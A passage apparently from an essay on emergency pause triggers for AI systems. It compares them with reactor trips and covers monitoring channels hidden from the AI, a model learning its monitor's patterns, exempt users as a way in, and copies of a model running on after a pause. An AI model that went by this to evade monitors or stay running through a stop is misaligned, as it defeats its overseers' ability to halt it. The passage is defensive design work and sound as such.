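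The best response is to keep at least two channels where the AI cannot observe or alter them. It can learn the patterns of a monitor it encounters every day far more easily than those of an outside company's security team. Changing the thresholds without notice would also help. Neither measure would work indefinitely against an AI more capable than the people choosing the channels and thresholds. Reactor instruments need recalibrating because they drift, but an AI's monitors would also need it because the AI itself would be changing. Error rates from last year's drills would therefore be of little use in predicting how well the trigger works on this year's model.

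A pause may harm hospitals or computer networks. When a reactor trips, other power stations make up the lost electricity within seconds, because grid operators keep spare capacity for this purpose. A hospital has no backup for its AI system unless someone has arranged one. A false pause could also stop the agents that defend computer networks, perhaps during an attack by a rival.

The developer could register essential users beforehand and switch them to an earlier model during a pause, while hospitals keep a way of working without AI. Perez's plans for a failed stop also include fallbacks that do not depend on AI. These preparations have to be made before a pause, because Anthropic could not separate one group of users from another when it needed to under the June order. But each exemption leaves something running, and an AI system or an intruder could try to get in through the exempt users.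 The earlier model should therefore have only the outside network access that the hospital needs.

A pause may not reach copies of an AI running elsewhere. Control rods drop into the one core they protect, where the whole chain reaction takes place. But in a network of agents, as Perez notes, a stop at one point may leave the same activity running at another. In July, OpenAI took ten days to find and stop every version of its research model, even though the copies were on its own machines.

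To find copies on rented computers, cloud operators could share technical fingerprints of the paused model and search for it, and every service that had accepted its credentials could refuse them. Both measures need agreements made in advance. If anyone can download the model's weights, or someone has stolen them, a trigger can still pause the developer's service, but there is no good way to stop the other copies.
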